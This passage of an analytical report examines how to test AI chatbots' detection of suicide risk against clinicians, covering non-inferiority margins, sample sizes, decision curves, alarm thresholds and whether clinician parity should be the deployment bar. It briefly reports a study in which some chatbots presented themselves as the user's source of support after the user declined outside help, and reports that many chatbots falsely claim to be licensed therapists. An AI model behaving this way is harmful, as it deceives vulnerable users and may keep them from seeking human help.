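The most direct way to choose a margin for sensitivity is to count the extra at-risk users a system could miss. For every 10,000 at-risk users, a 5-point margin allows up to 500 more misses and a 10-point margin up to 1,000. If clinicians catch 80%, they miss 2,000, so those margins would allow 25% and 50% more misses. A million or more ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a 5-point margin would allow about 50,000 more misses a week.

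How many extra misses are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag and on whether a clinician would otherwise have read the conversation. That limit can't be calculated from these numbers alone, but reporting them shows how many more people the system might miss, which makes the developer's choice of limit much easier to challenge.

Drug regulators set the margin at the narrower of two limits, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. One is statistical and requires a new drug to keep some of the older drug's benefit, typically at least half. The other is a judgment of the smallest difference that matters clinically. In risk detection, the statistical limit depends on what clinicians are compared with. Suppose clinicians catch 70% of at-risk users with a false alarm rate of 5%. Flagging people at random at that rate would catch 5%, so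 keeping half the clinicians' advantage would allow an absurd margin of more than 30 points. It is more sensible to compare clinicians with the best cheap alternative. If that is a keyword search that catches 60% at the same false alarm rate, the margin is 5 points.

A margin based on how much clinicians vary is harder to defend. The rationale is that if their sensitivities have a standard deviation of 14 points, a patient already risks seeing someone much worse than average, so a 5-point shortfall looks minor. But a system's shortfall affects all its users, not just one clinician's patients. Basing the margin on variation also makes it loosest for the tasks on which clinicians are least consistent, and some of that variation comes from different alarm thresholds rather than different skill.

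Convention is an even weaker basis for choosing a margin, because a developer could find a precedent for 5, 8 or 10 percentage points. Many AI studies use 5. *Advanced Restriction Imaging and Reconstruction Technology for Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging (ART-Pro)*, which compares two kinds of scan, uses 8 for sensitivity and 10 for specificity. *Development and Crossover Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence‐Assisted System* used 8 and 10 for specificity on two different tasks. *A single-center prospective study evaluating the usefulness of artificial intelligence* used 10 for overall accuracy.

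Margins taken from earlier trials may also lack a clear justification. *Ultra-low dose of rituximab in rheumatoid arthritis* found three earlier trials with the same margin and no clear explanation for it. It kept that margin, partly because it equaled the measurement error in the disease score. But a difference that could be measurement error in one patient's score can still be important between two group averages. Wide margins also make trials cheaper, because they require fewer patients.

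A fixed absolute margin can become too loose if clinicians do worse than expected. A ten-point margin is an eighth of clinicians' sensitivity if they catch 80% of cases, but a third if they catch 30%. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* found that almost a quarter of the analyses with an absolute margin gave a different result when the margin was recalculated. Ten analyses could no longer claim non-inferiority, and none had included a warning that this could happen.

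An equivalence or non-inferiority test can't make up for a poor baseline, whatever margin it uses. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that these tests presuppose a well-established standard. Clinicians' predictions of future self-harm hardly meet that condition, because their high-risk ratings were little more informative than the overall rate of self-harm. A system that matched them could therefore be nearly useless.

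### How standards can drift downward

Suppose clinicians catch 80% of at-risk users, and the first version of a system truly catches 75% but passes a test that allows it to be up to 5 percentage points worse. The developer then compares the second version with the first and allows another 5 points. If this continues, the fourth version could catch only 60%, even though each version "matched" its comparator. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes the same process in medicine, where a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next trial.

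That example is close to the worst case, because a version that is truly 5 points worse has only a 2.5% chance of passing. Smaller losses are more likely to pass. In a study with 1,000 at-risk cases per side, a version that is 2.5 points worse would pass more than a quarter of the time. Developers can also test many versions, and if they test ten that are each 5 points worse, the chance that at least one passes is about one in five.

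*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing each margin partly on the original evidence for the comparator. For risk detection, the simplest equivalent is to compare every new version of the system with the original clinician baseline, using fresh cases if the old ones may have leaked into the training data.

### How many cases a test needs

If the system and the clinicians read different cases and both have a true sensitivity of s, the number of at-risk cases needed on each side is approximately:

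cases per side = 7.85 × 2s(1 − s) ÷ δ²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and an 80% chance that an equally good system passes. At 80% sensitivity, a 10-point margin requires about 250 at-risk cases per side. A 5-point margin requires about 1,000, because halving the margin quadruples the number. With a 5-point margin, the number rises to about 2,900 if the system is really 2 points worse than the clinicians and falls to about 490 if it is 2 points better.

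Researchers can use fewer cases if they give the system and the clinicians the same ones. Cases that both catch or both miss don't contribute to the difference between them, so the uncertainty comes from cases that only one catches. If these make up a share d of the at-risk cases, and the system and the clinicians are equally good, the formula becomes 7.85 × d ÷ δ².

| At-risk cases that only one side catches | 10-point margin | 5-point margin |
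|---|---|---|
| 32% (unrelated mistakes) | 250 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 160 | 630 |
| 10% | 80 | 310 |

Testing the system and the clinicians on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed from 2,000 to 1,000, even when their mistakes are unrelated. If they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, the number needed is smaller still.

These sample sizes are harder to reach when risk is rare. The aneurysm trial needs 694 patients with an aneurysm, but only about 12% of the patients scanned have one, so it has to recruit 5,784. At a prevalence of 0.15%, a random sample would need about 420,000 chatbot users to include 630 who are at risk. Testing specificity also takes a large sample. With a false alarm rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, the first formula gives about 6,200 safe conversations per side.

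*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests in which developers explain how they chose the number of cases and runs, what size of difference the test could detect, and whether the results depend on one another. If a study can detect only shortfalls of 20 points or more, researchers should state that limit beside any claim that the system matches clinicians.

### Clinicians are a sample too

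The calculations so far treat the clinicians' sensitivity as if it came from one person. A claim about clinicians in general has to allow for the chance that another group would have scored differently. The six Brightside clinicians' sensitivities averaged 0.53, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The standard error of the average is 0.14 ÷ √6, or 0.057. With only six clinicians, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way, from roughly 0.38 to 0.68.

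GPT-4's sensitivity of 0.62 was nine points above the six clinicians' average, but the interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +24 points, so GPT-4 would have failed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. Adding more patients would barely have narrowed the interval. Estimating the average to within 5 points would have required about 30 clinicians who varied as much as these six.

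Radiologists handle this problem with multi-reader, multi-case studies, in which several people read many scans and the analysis treats both readers and scans as samples. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required this design for evaluating imaging before it went on sale. In a fully crossed study, every reader sees every case. In a split-plot study, groups of readers see different sets of cases, which reduces the work for each person. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* says these studies are especially common for software that assists clinicians, but the statistics also suit comparing clinicians with software working alone.

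For a fully crossed study with R clinicians and C at-risk cases, a simple version of the calculation is:

variance of average sensitivity = V₁ ÷ R + V₂ ÷ C + V₃ ÷ (R × C)

V₁ measures how much clinicians differ, V₂ how much cases differ in difficulty, and V₃ the remaining variation, such as a clinician's trouble with one particular case. Suppose these are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.13. Six clinicians reading 140 cases then give a standard error of 6.5 points. Increasing the number of cases to 1,400 reduces it only to 5.8 points. Increasing the number of clinicians to 24 instead reduces it to 4.0 points, and takes 3,360 readings rather than 8,400.

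When clinicians read cases in their normal work, each usually reads a different set. Researchers still have to account for similarities among each clinician's decisions. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* did this by grouping disputed mammograms by the pair of readers who settled them.

A company that only wants to know whether software matches its own six reviewers doesn't need to generalize to other clinicians, so it can leave out the uncertainty that comes from which clinicians were recruited. Whether or not the result is meant to generalize, McCaslin and colleagues call in their standard for a measure of uncertainty beside the human score, so an average alone isn't enough.

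### Testing whether a system can replace one rater

When there is no independent reference standard, researchers can test whether a system agrees with a panel of clinicians as well as another clinician would. The alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues, described earlier, compares the system with each clinician in turn on how well each agrees with the rest of the panel. The test allows for the system's lower cost with a margin of 20 percentage points when the humans are experts and 10 when they are crowd-workers, so the standard is loosest for replacing the most skilled people.

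When risk is rare, the test can also pass a system that misses every at-risk user. Suppose three clinicians each correctly label the same 100 conversations, ten of them at risk, and a system never flags anyone. The system ties with each clinician on the 90 safe conversations, and the test counts ties in favor of both. The system therefore does at least as well as each clinician on 90% of conversations, while each clinician does at least as well as the system on 100%. The 10-point gap is significantly smaller than the 20-point allowance, so the system passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which any test on rare risk should use.

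*AltRA-Test* avoids that failure by using Krippendorff's alpha. Replacing one of the three clinicians with the system that never flags anyone would reduce alpha from 1 to 0.47. With panels of three, the test's margin is:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among the humans)

The system passes if the data rule out a fall in alpha larger than the margin, with a 5% error rate. For example, the VERA-MH clinicians' alpha of 0.77 gives a margin of 0.023. Adding the model judge as an extra rater lowered alpha only to 0.76, but adding a rater is not the same as replacing one.

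The margin widens as human raters disagree more, so a model that answers at random can pass when their alpha is below 0.1. *AltRA-Test* therefore recommends an alpha of at least 0.2. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies in the study by Jafari and colleagues reached only 0.15, so passing against that panel would be weak evidence that a model matches psychiatrists.

The test did well when its developers could check it against known answers. On a set of labeled photographs, it passed eight of the nine model setups that were at least as accurate as the average person and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of comparisons when given a standard prompt and in 47% when given their best prompt. Results depended heavily on the task, so a model's pass on one kind of labeling is poor evidence that it would pass on another.

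Neither test can reveal mistakes that the system shares with the panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, a system gets the best possible score by always copying the majority, even when the majority is wrong. A system can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters. On a chatbot safety dataset, four models passed against the whole pool, but three of them failed against Latinx raters alone.

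Agreement tests are therefore useful for deciding whether software can take over labeling from a panel that researchers already trust, but they provide weak evidence that the software detects danger. FDA researchers have developed a related method for radiology. In *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device*, Hu, Sahiner and colleagues apply it to software that outlines organs or lesions on scans.

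### What reviews of comparison studies found

Claims that AI matched clinicians were common in medical imaging well before the evidence was strong. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomized studies published up to 2019. In 61 of them, the abstract described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians. But the median study had four experts, 58 studies were at high risk of bias, and six tested the AI in a real clinical setting. If four experts varied as much as the Brightside clinicians, the interval for their average would extend about 22 points either way.

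Software for diagnosing cataracts in children was 98% accurate in an earlier, non-randomized test, but 87% accurate in one of the first randomized trials in that review. Senior consultants in the trial were 99% accurate.

Some later studies used more clinicians. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of cancer research, found an average of 12 clinicians per model. The number ranged from 1 to 109, so a few large studies may have raised the average, and we can't tell from it how much the typical study has improved since 2019.

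Multi-reader studies have stayed small. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, by Zhao, Packer and colleagues, reviewed 34 that tested whether AI helps radiologists, rather than whether AI matches them. The studies had a median of 5.5 readers and about 160 images, and on average nearly half the cases showed cancer. Half the studies raised concerns about bias, mostly because readers saw the same images twice and might have remembered them.

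Researchers also still neglect the benefits of paired analysis. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*, a 2026 review, pooled eight studies in which AI and clinicians assessed the same patients. The AI's sensitivity was 88% and the clinicians' was 77%, but the studies lacked formal paired tests.

Research on language models has similar weaknesses. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a 2025 review of 20 studies, found that results varied widely, perhaps because the studies differed in the people tested, the prompts and the information supplied. The review assessed bias with a tool designed for older prediction models because no such tool existed for language models.

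## Choosing when the system should raise an alarm

A developer that sets the alarm threshold to match clinicians' sensitivity and specificity also adopts their balance between misses and false alarms. That balance may suit a clinic, where a flag usually leads to a few more questions from someone who is already treating the patient. On a chatbot with millions of users, a flag might lead a stranger to read a private conversation or send police to the user's home. Clinicians in a test may not have weighed these consequences. The six at Brightside answered yes or no on a questionnaire, and their answers had no effect on the patients.

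### The cost of misses and false alarms

Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. With prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity c, a detector's errors cost, on average per user:

expected cost = p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − c)F

M is the extra harm from leaving an at-risk user unflagged. It excludes harm that the user would have suffered even after a flag.

Suppose one operating point has a higher sensitivity than another, by Δs, but also a higher false alarm rate, by Δf. It saves p·Δs·M in misses and adds (1 − p)·Δf·F in false alarms, so it is the better choice when:

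M ÷ F > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (Δf ÷ Δs)

In the Brightside study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 71%, while Clinician 2 had 32% and 95%, so Δs is 0.30 and Δf is 0.24. In the test set, where 41% of patients had a plan, GPT-4 is the better choice if a miss is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm. The table also includes flagging nobody and flagging everybody, and shows the range of M ÷ F in which each choice is best.

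| Prevalence | Flag nobody | Clinician 2 | GPT-4 | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.1 | 1.1 to 2.7 | above 2.7 |
| 1% | below 15 | 15 to 79 | 79 to 185 | above 185 |
| 0.15% | below 104 | 104 to 533 | 533 to 1,244 | above 1,244 |

Almost everyone would agree that missing a suicidal patient is worse than one false alarm, so GPT-4's operating point looks like the obvious choice in the test set. But at a prevalence of 0.15%, someone has to decide whether finding one more at-risk user is worth 533 more false alarms. Reasonable people could disagree, and their answer should depend on how a false alarm affects the user.

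The figure of 533 is probably too high, because both detectors would wrongly flag ordinary chatbot users less often than Brightside patients. If only the 2% of users who sound distressed could trigger false alarms, as in the earlier example, the figure falls to about 10. A developer therefore can't work out the right operating point from the test set alone, even if everyone agrees on how to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

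### Net benefit and decision curves

Since people disagree about the cost ratio, it helps to compare detectors across a range of ratios. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain how to do this with a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = s·p − (1 − c)(1 − p)·w, where w = t ÷ (1 − t)

Here t is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of being at risk at which acting is worthwhile, and w is F ÷ M in the notation above. Someone who would accept nine false alarms to find one real case has a t of 10%, which makes w one-ninth. Net benefit is how much a detector improves on flagging nobody, which always scores zero, and it is measured in correctly flagged users.

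The next table gives the net benefit per 10,000 users at a prevalence of 1%.

| Threshold probability | False alarms worth one real case | GPT-4 | Clinician 2 | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 48 | 30 | 50 |
| 1% | 99 | 33 | 27 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 3 | 22 | −102 |

At a threshold probability of 1%, using GPT-4 is worth as much as finding 33 at-risk users with no false alarms. At 2%, its false alarms cancel out nearly all of its benefit, and Clinician 2 is much better. A decision curve plots each detector's net benefit against the threshold probability, so readers can find the threshold that matches how they weigh missed cases against false alarms and see which detector is best there.

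A clinician who only answered yes or no has the same sensitivity and specificity at every point on the curve, while a system that estimates probabilities can use a different setting at each point. This gives the system an advantage unless researchers ask clinicians for probabilities too. The estimates must also be accurate, so that about 10 in every 100 users given a 10% risk are truly at risk. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every estimate by ten would leave the area under the ROC curve unchanged but wrongly reassure people in danger.

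Researchers have drawn such curves for self-harm. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self-harm* predicted self-harm and suicide within 30 days among people prescribed medication for opioid dependence. The model had a higher net benefit than screening everybody only above a threshold probability of 0.06%, which means accepting about 1,700 false alarms per real case.

### Objections to putting a price on a missed case

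Every alarm threshold weighs missing a suicidal person against raising some number of false alarms, even if nobody states the number, though many people will find that comparison wrong. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) notes that choosing the threshold with the fewest total errors treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A developer that copies clinicians' operating point also accepts a relative weighting of the two errors, without anyone having examined it.

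The harm of a miss also depends on how much the action would have helped, so it is not equal to the harm of a death. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks that causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking for patients whose risk is at least 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, it is worth taking from 5%. In the same way, if nobody acts on a crisis-line notice, failing to show one does little harm, however terrible a suicide is.

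The objection that nobody knows the ratio is harder to answer. Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that reliable data on costs are rare and may not apply in another place or time, and that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently. They suggest asking people for the most and the fewest false alarms they would tolerate to find one real case. If a system has a higher net benefit than clinicians across that whole range, the exact ratio doesn't matter. If the net benefit curves cross within the range, the developer has to choose a ratio and defend it.

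Economic studies can narrow the range for a particular action. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) cites an analysis of American primary care. With a specificity of 95%, a program of safety planning and phone calls would be cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, the figure was 1.7%. A model whose flags are right 1% of the time could therefore justify the planning and calls but not the therapy.

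Some psychiatrists reject acting on risk categories altogether. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, cite a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false alarms and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They argue that services should try to give every patient adequate care, which in this report's terms means flagging everyone. That is a good argument for clinics, where everyone is already a patient, and for simple measures such as a permanent link to a crisis line. But no company can have trained people read every conversation. The 1983 study also tested predictions of suicide, which is a different task from noticing that someone has written about it.

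### What a false alarm costs depends on the action

The least disruptive response is a gentle question about suicide. A user who isn't at risk may be puzzled or annoyed, but can say no and carry on. *Association Between Suicide-Related Outcomes and Primary Care Outpatient Visits*, a review of screening by family doctors, notes that people are less likely to discuss suicidal thoughts if nobody asks directly. The threshold for asking can therefore be low.

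Asking a user a question can also make later alarms more accurate. Suppose one in eight flagged users is at risk, and the chatbot asks every flagged user about suicide. If 80% of those at risk say yes and 1% of the others do, about 92% of the users who say yes are at risk. The other 20% of those at risk say no, which is a reason to keep paying attention after that answer.

A chatbot that asks too readily could still become tiresome. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to connect warning signs "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the safety summaries. That is mildly reassuring, but the tests don't show how people react when a chatbot wrongly suspects they are suicidal.

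A crisis-line notice does a user little harm the first time, but it may not help much either. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 53 adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. They had often turned to it because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening other people, so a notice may send them back to the kind of help they were avoiding. Research cited in the paper found that crisis lines reduce callers' immediate risk, but that few people call after seeing a notice out of context.

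The developer also has to decide how often to repeat advice to seek outside help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused outside help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals.

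Neither stopping early nor always persisting looks right when a chatbot urges a user to seek outside help. Chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could discourage the user from seeking other help. But only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Every simulated user had disclosed suicidal thoughts, so the study can't show how much ten rounds of unwanted advice would bother someone the chatbot had misread.

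Human review reduces the user's privacy, even if the reviewer decides within a minute that nothing is wrong. American schools that use software to monitor students' accounts provide some evidence of how often this happens. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that one Kansas district received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Homework triggered over 200 of the alerts. The software also looked for other problems, such as nudity, so the two-thirds figure isn't a false alarm rate for suicide risk. School officials said the software had also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

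If users know that strangers may read what they write, some may stop writing about suicide. Direct evidence of this for chatbots is lacking, but in *Understanding the Profile and Needs of Abused Men*, 65% of callers to a British domestic violence charity said they would not have called if the line hadn't been confidential. What people say they would have done is weak evidence, and these callers had particular reasons for secrecy, but even a much smaller effect would matter.

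Unlike the other drawbacks, silence also affects users whom the system never flags, and it can cancel out the benefit of a sensitive threshold. Suppose a system at GPT-4's operating point catches 62% of at-risk users, but fear of being reported leads half of all at-risk users to hide their suicidal thoughts. If the system misses everyone who hides them, it will catch only 31%, slightly fewer than Clinician 2's 32%. A test on old conversations can't detect this effect, because people wrote them before the policy changed. A developer could look for it by introducing the policy for a random group of users and checking whether fewer of them disclose suicidal thoughts than other users do.

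### Trusted contacts and emergency services

A trusted contact alert reveals the user's possible state of mind to someone they know. OpenAI introduced the opt-in feature for adults in May 2026. The contact must accept an invitation within a week. Before the human review described earlier, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. The alert gives only the general reason for concern and none of the conversation.

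These precautions reduce the harm from a false alarm but can't eliminate it. The contact may still panic, or treat the user differently afterward. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing", and its announcement doesn't include an error rate. Users choose the contact and can remove that person at any time, so they have at least accepted some risk of a mistaken alert. This justifies a lower threshold for sending alerts than a company could defend if it contacted relatives without permission.

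ChatGPT's crisis feature alerts a contact the user has named, so it can't help anyone who hasn't set it up, whatever its alarm threshold. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that setting it up may be difficult for someone in crisis. If a tenth of at-risk users had named a contact and the system detected 80% of that group, alerts would reach the contacts of only 8% of all at-risk users.

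Calling emergency services can do the most harm. Reason's *Does spying on laptops really prevent high school suicides* (2024) describes a 16-year-old whose family woke to armed police in the middle of the night because software had flagged a poem she wrote years earlier. She was not in danger. In Polk County, Florida, according to Lurye, nearly 500 school alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. Those figures don't show how many of the hospitalizations were necessary.

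The harm an alarm can cause also differs between users. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, one person said some police officers beat and handcuffed them, while others treated them kindly. All the therapists interviewed for *I'm Going to Do Everything I Can* were queer, and most did not want to rely on 911 in a crisis. A threshold that is reasonable on average may therefore be too low for people at greater risk from a police visit.

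Even a correct flag may do harm if it leads to forced treatment. Emanuel, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied people whom physicians evaluated for involuntary hospitalization, using the fact that some physicians hospitalize more of their patients than others. Among people whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would not, hospitalization nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. About 43% of those evaluated were in this group, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

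That result comes from one local system and doesn't apply to people whom nearly every physician would hospitalize. But the cases physicians disagree about are the ones a small change in the threshold would affect. If hospitalization makes outcomes worse for these people, M in the cost formula is negative for them, and lowering the threshold does harm even when it identifies more people who are truly suicidal.

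The 988 Lifeline, the American crisis line, recommends that counselors contact emergency services only if harm is imminent or in progress and they can't agree on a less invasive plan with the caller (988 Lifeline, *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*). CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reports that about 1% of nearly 2 million calls led to an involuntary rescue, as did a quarter of the calls from people at imminent risk. Even so, about one in five adults worried that using the line could bring police or forced hospitalization. A chatbot that called emergency services more readily would probably make more people too afraid to speak.

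### Limited reviewers

When people have to check each flag, the number of reviewers limits how low the threshold can go. The detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag about 11,400 of a million users. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 950 hours. A service with a million weekly users would therefore need 24 full-time reviewers, and one with 800 million would need about 19,000. Trusted Contact needs far fewer because it covers only people who have named a contact.

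When there are too few reviewers, false alarms delay help for people in danger. A more sensitive threshold can then mean that fewer people get help in time, because real cases wait in a longer queue. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also begin to dismiss real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

Hospitals already take workload into account when they set alert thresholds. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes showing clinical teams how many alerts each possible threshold would produce, what share of those alerts would be right, and what share of cases the alerts would catch. The teams then choose a threshold that produces no more alerts than they can handle.

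Fixing the workload also makes it simple to compare an algorithm with existing practice. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* made this comparison for young emergency department patients. Screening flagged 8.1% of them, so the researchers set the algorithm to flag the same share. The algorithm identified 50.7% of those who later attempted suicide, compared with 36.5% for screening. Because both flagged the same number of patients, the algorithm also raised fewer false alarms, so it was better regardless of how missed cases are weighed against false alarms.

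A company that sets its threshold by how many conversations its reviewers can read still has to justify that threshold, because it could hire more reviewers. One reviewer who spends five minutes per conversation can read 480 in a 40-hour week. If the next 480 conversations below the threshold would include five people at risk, a company that doesn't hire another reviewer has decided that finding those five isn't worth the salary. The company should estimate how many people at risk it would find by sampling conversations just below the threshold.

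### Several thresholds and several comparison groups

Because the consequences of a mistake differ so much between actions, one system may need a separate threshold for each. The message about the tablets justifies a direct question about suicide, but not a call to the police. If the user then says they have 40 tablets and intend to take them tonight, the estimated risk rises and a stronger response may be justified. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies* makes a similar distinction for hospital records. A permanent warning on a child's chart needs high specificity, while a search for possible cases needs high sensitivity.

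A chatbot that doesn't produce a risk score can't have numerical thresholds, but its developer can give it separate instructions for each action. In a test of five sets of instructions, more cautious wording reduced misses and increased false alarms.

Each threshold also needs its own comparison group, made up of people who make the same decision with the same consequences in mind.

| Action | Who to compare with | What they decide |
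|---|---|---|
| Ask a gentle question | Clinicians chatting with the same role players | Whether to ask about suicide |
| Show a crisis-line notice | Crisis-line counselors reading the conversation so far | Whether to suggest outside help now |
| Send for human review | Staff who would otherwise screen conversations | Which ones to read, with the same limit on the number |
| Alert a trusted contact | Clinicians who know what the alert will say | Whether telling the contact is likely to help |
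| Call emergency services | Experienced crisis-line counselors | Whether danger is imminent and no less invasive plan is possible |

A system could match clinicians at deciding when to ask a question and still be much worse than crisis counselors at deciding when to call for help. But testing each action separately gives a developer more chances to pass by luck, so the developer should publish all five results, including the failures.

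## Whether matching clinicians is the right condition for deployment

A developer with results for all five actions still has to decide whether they are good enough to release the system. An obvious candidate for this deployment bar is clinician parity, which means performing as well as clinicians do. The case for parity has three premises. Clinicians are the accepted standard of care, so software that matches them should be acceptable too. Their performance is attainable, whereas requiring zero misses would keep every system out of use. The public also understands the comparison, because most people know roughly what a psychiatrist or counselor does.

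### Are clinicians a high enough standard?

Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, defended the first premise before an FDA advisory committee in November 2025. According to the FDA's minutes, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), he cautioned against expecting perfection and compared such tools to automated cars, which are judged against human performance. If society accepts clinicians' mistakes, it seems inconsistent to reject software that makes no more of them.

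Clinicians miss many patients at risk. In hospital studies, they rated as high risk only 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves. NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, reports that of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. A system that only matched those ratings would miss 80% of the patients who go on to die by suicide.

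The ratings could still be informative despite that figure. If staff rated 97% of all patients as low or no risk, the other 3% would account for a fifth of the deaths, and their risk would be about eight times everyone else's. The figure concerns prediction, so it is a strong objection to using clinicians' performance as the standard for predicting suicide. It is a weak objection to using that standard for reading a message, which clinicians do much better.

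Even if a system misses no more people than clinicians do, it may miss the same people every time. Suppose clinicians and a system each miss 20% of at-risk people at any one contact. If different clinicians miss different people at random, fewer than 1% will remain unnoticed after three contacts. If the system always misses people who hint at their risk in a particular way, 20% will remain unnoticed however many conversations they have. The FDA committee listed "bias magnified at scale" among the risks of AI therapy.

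The difference is smaller in practice. Clinicians share training and habits, and someone who hides suicidal thoughts from one may hide them from all. A company can also correct a blind spot for every user at once, whereas *Suicide Risk Assessment* (Carter and Spittal, 2018) cites an often-quoted estimate that research findings take 17 years to reach clinical practice. But the company has to find the blind spot first, and a user whose risk the system missed is unlikely to report it.

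When a clinician misses a patient's risk, a colleague or a later appointment may also catch it, while a chatbot may have no such follow-up. If follow-up catches half of the 20% that clinicians miss, a system without it would have to miss no more than 10% to leave users equally safe. Nobody has measured how much follow-up catches, and the deaths among patients rated low risk suggest that it often fails. Clinicians may not learn that their ratings were poor. By Carter and Spittal's figures, about 17 of every 1,000 patients treated in hospital for self-harm die by suicide within a year, so a clinician who rated all of them low risk would seem to be right 98% of the time.

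Accountability is harder to replace. Jacobson told the committee that developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. But Andrew Trister, of the health technology company Verily, said that liability usually falls on whoever deploys the tool, because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice arrangements. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, warned that companies might use FDA authorization to defend themselves against people their products had harmed. Even if a chatbot and a clinician miss risks equally often, a user failed by the chatbot could therefore have less recourse than a patient failed by the clinician.

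### Users who would never have seen a clinician

For many users, matching clinicians may be too demanding a condition. The adults surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues had often turned to a chatbot because they couldn't reach a professional. Their alternatives were to tell no one, use a search engine or talk to a friend. A system that detects 50% of at-risk users when clinicians would detect 80% doesn't meet the condition, but withholding it doesn't help someone who can't reach a clinician. Even if a developer can eventually match clinicians, doing so may take years, and the system could do some good in the meantime.

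Some evidence from treatment supports the same conclusion. Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health products, told the FDA committee that digital tools for depression and anxiety help most when people receive no other care. Torous, a committee member, was concerned that many of the underlying studies had compared the tools with waiting lists or other inactive controls. That is a fair criticism of a claim about treatment, but many chatbot users are in much the same position as people on a waiting list.

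The objection is stronger for general-purpose chatbots. Whether or not the developer has a good detector, people will keep using them for homework and recipes, and some will write about suicide. Holding the detector back until it matches clinicians leaves those users without one. Matching clinicians makes more sense as a condition for marketing a chatbot as mental health support, since the marketing may attract people who would otherwise have looked for a clinician.

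One good reply is that a lower bar for people without a clinician could become permanent. The FDA committee worried that underserved groups would get care from bots while everyone else got it from people. The other is that a chatbot can change what the user would have done without it, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes ChatGPT did. If that happens often, a developer can't justify a weak detector by saying that users have nobody to talk to.

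### What people understand by the comparison

The phrase "as good as a clinician" can suggest much more than a test has shown. A clinician who notices danger usually acts on it and asks again at the next appointment. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, warn that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy. Two researchers told the FDA committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, so some users may already think they have a clinician.

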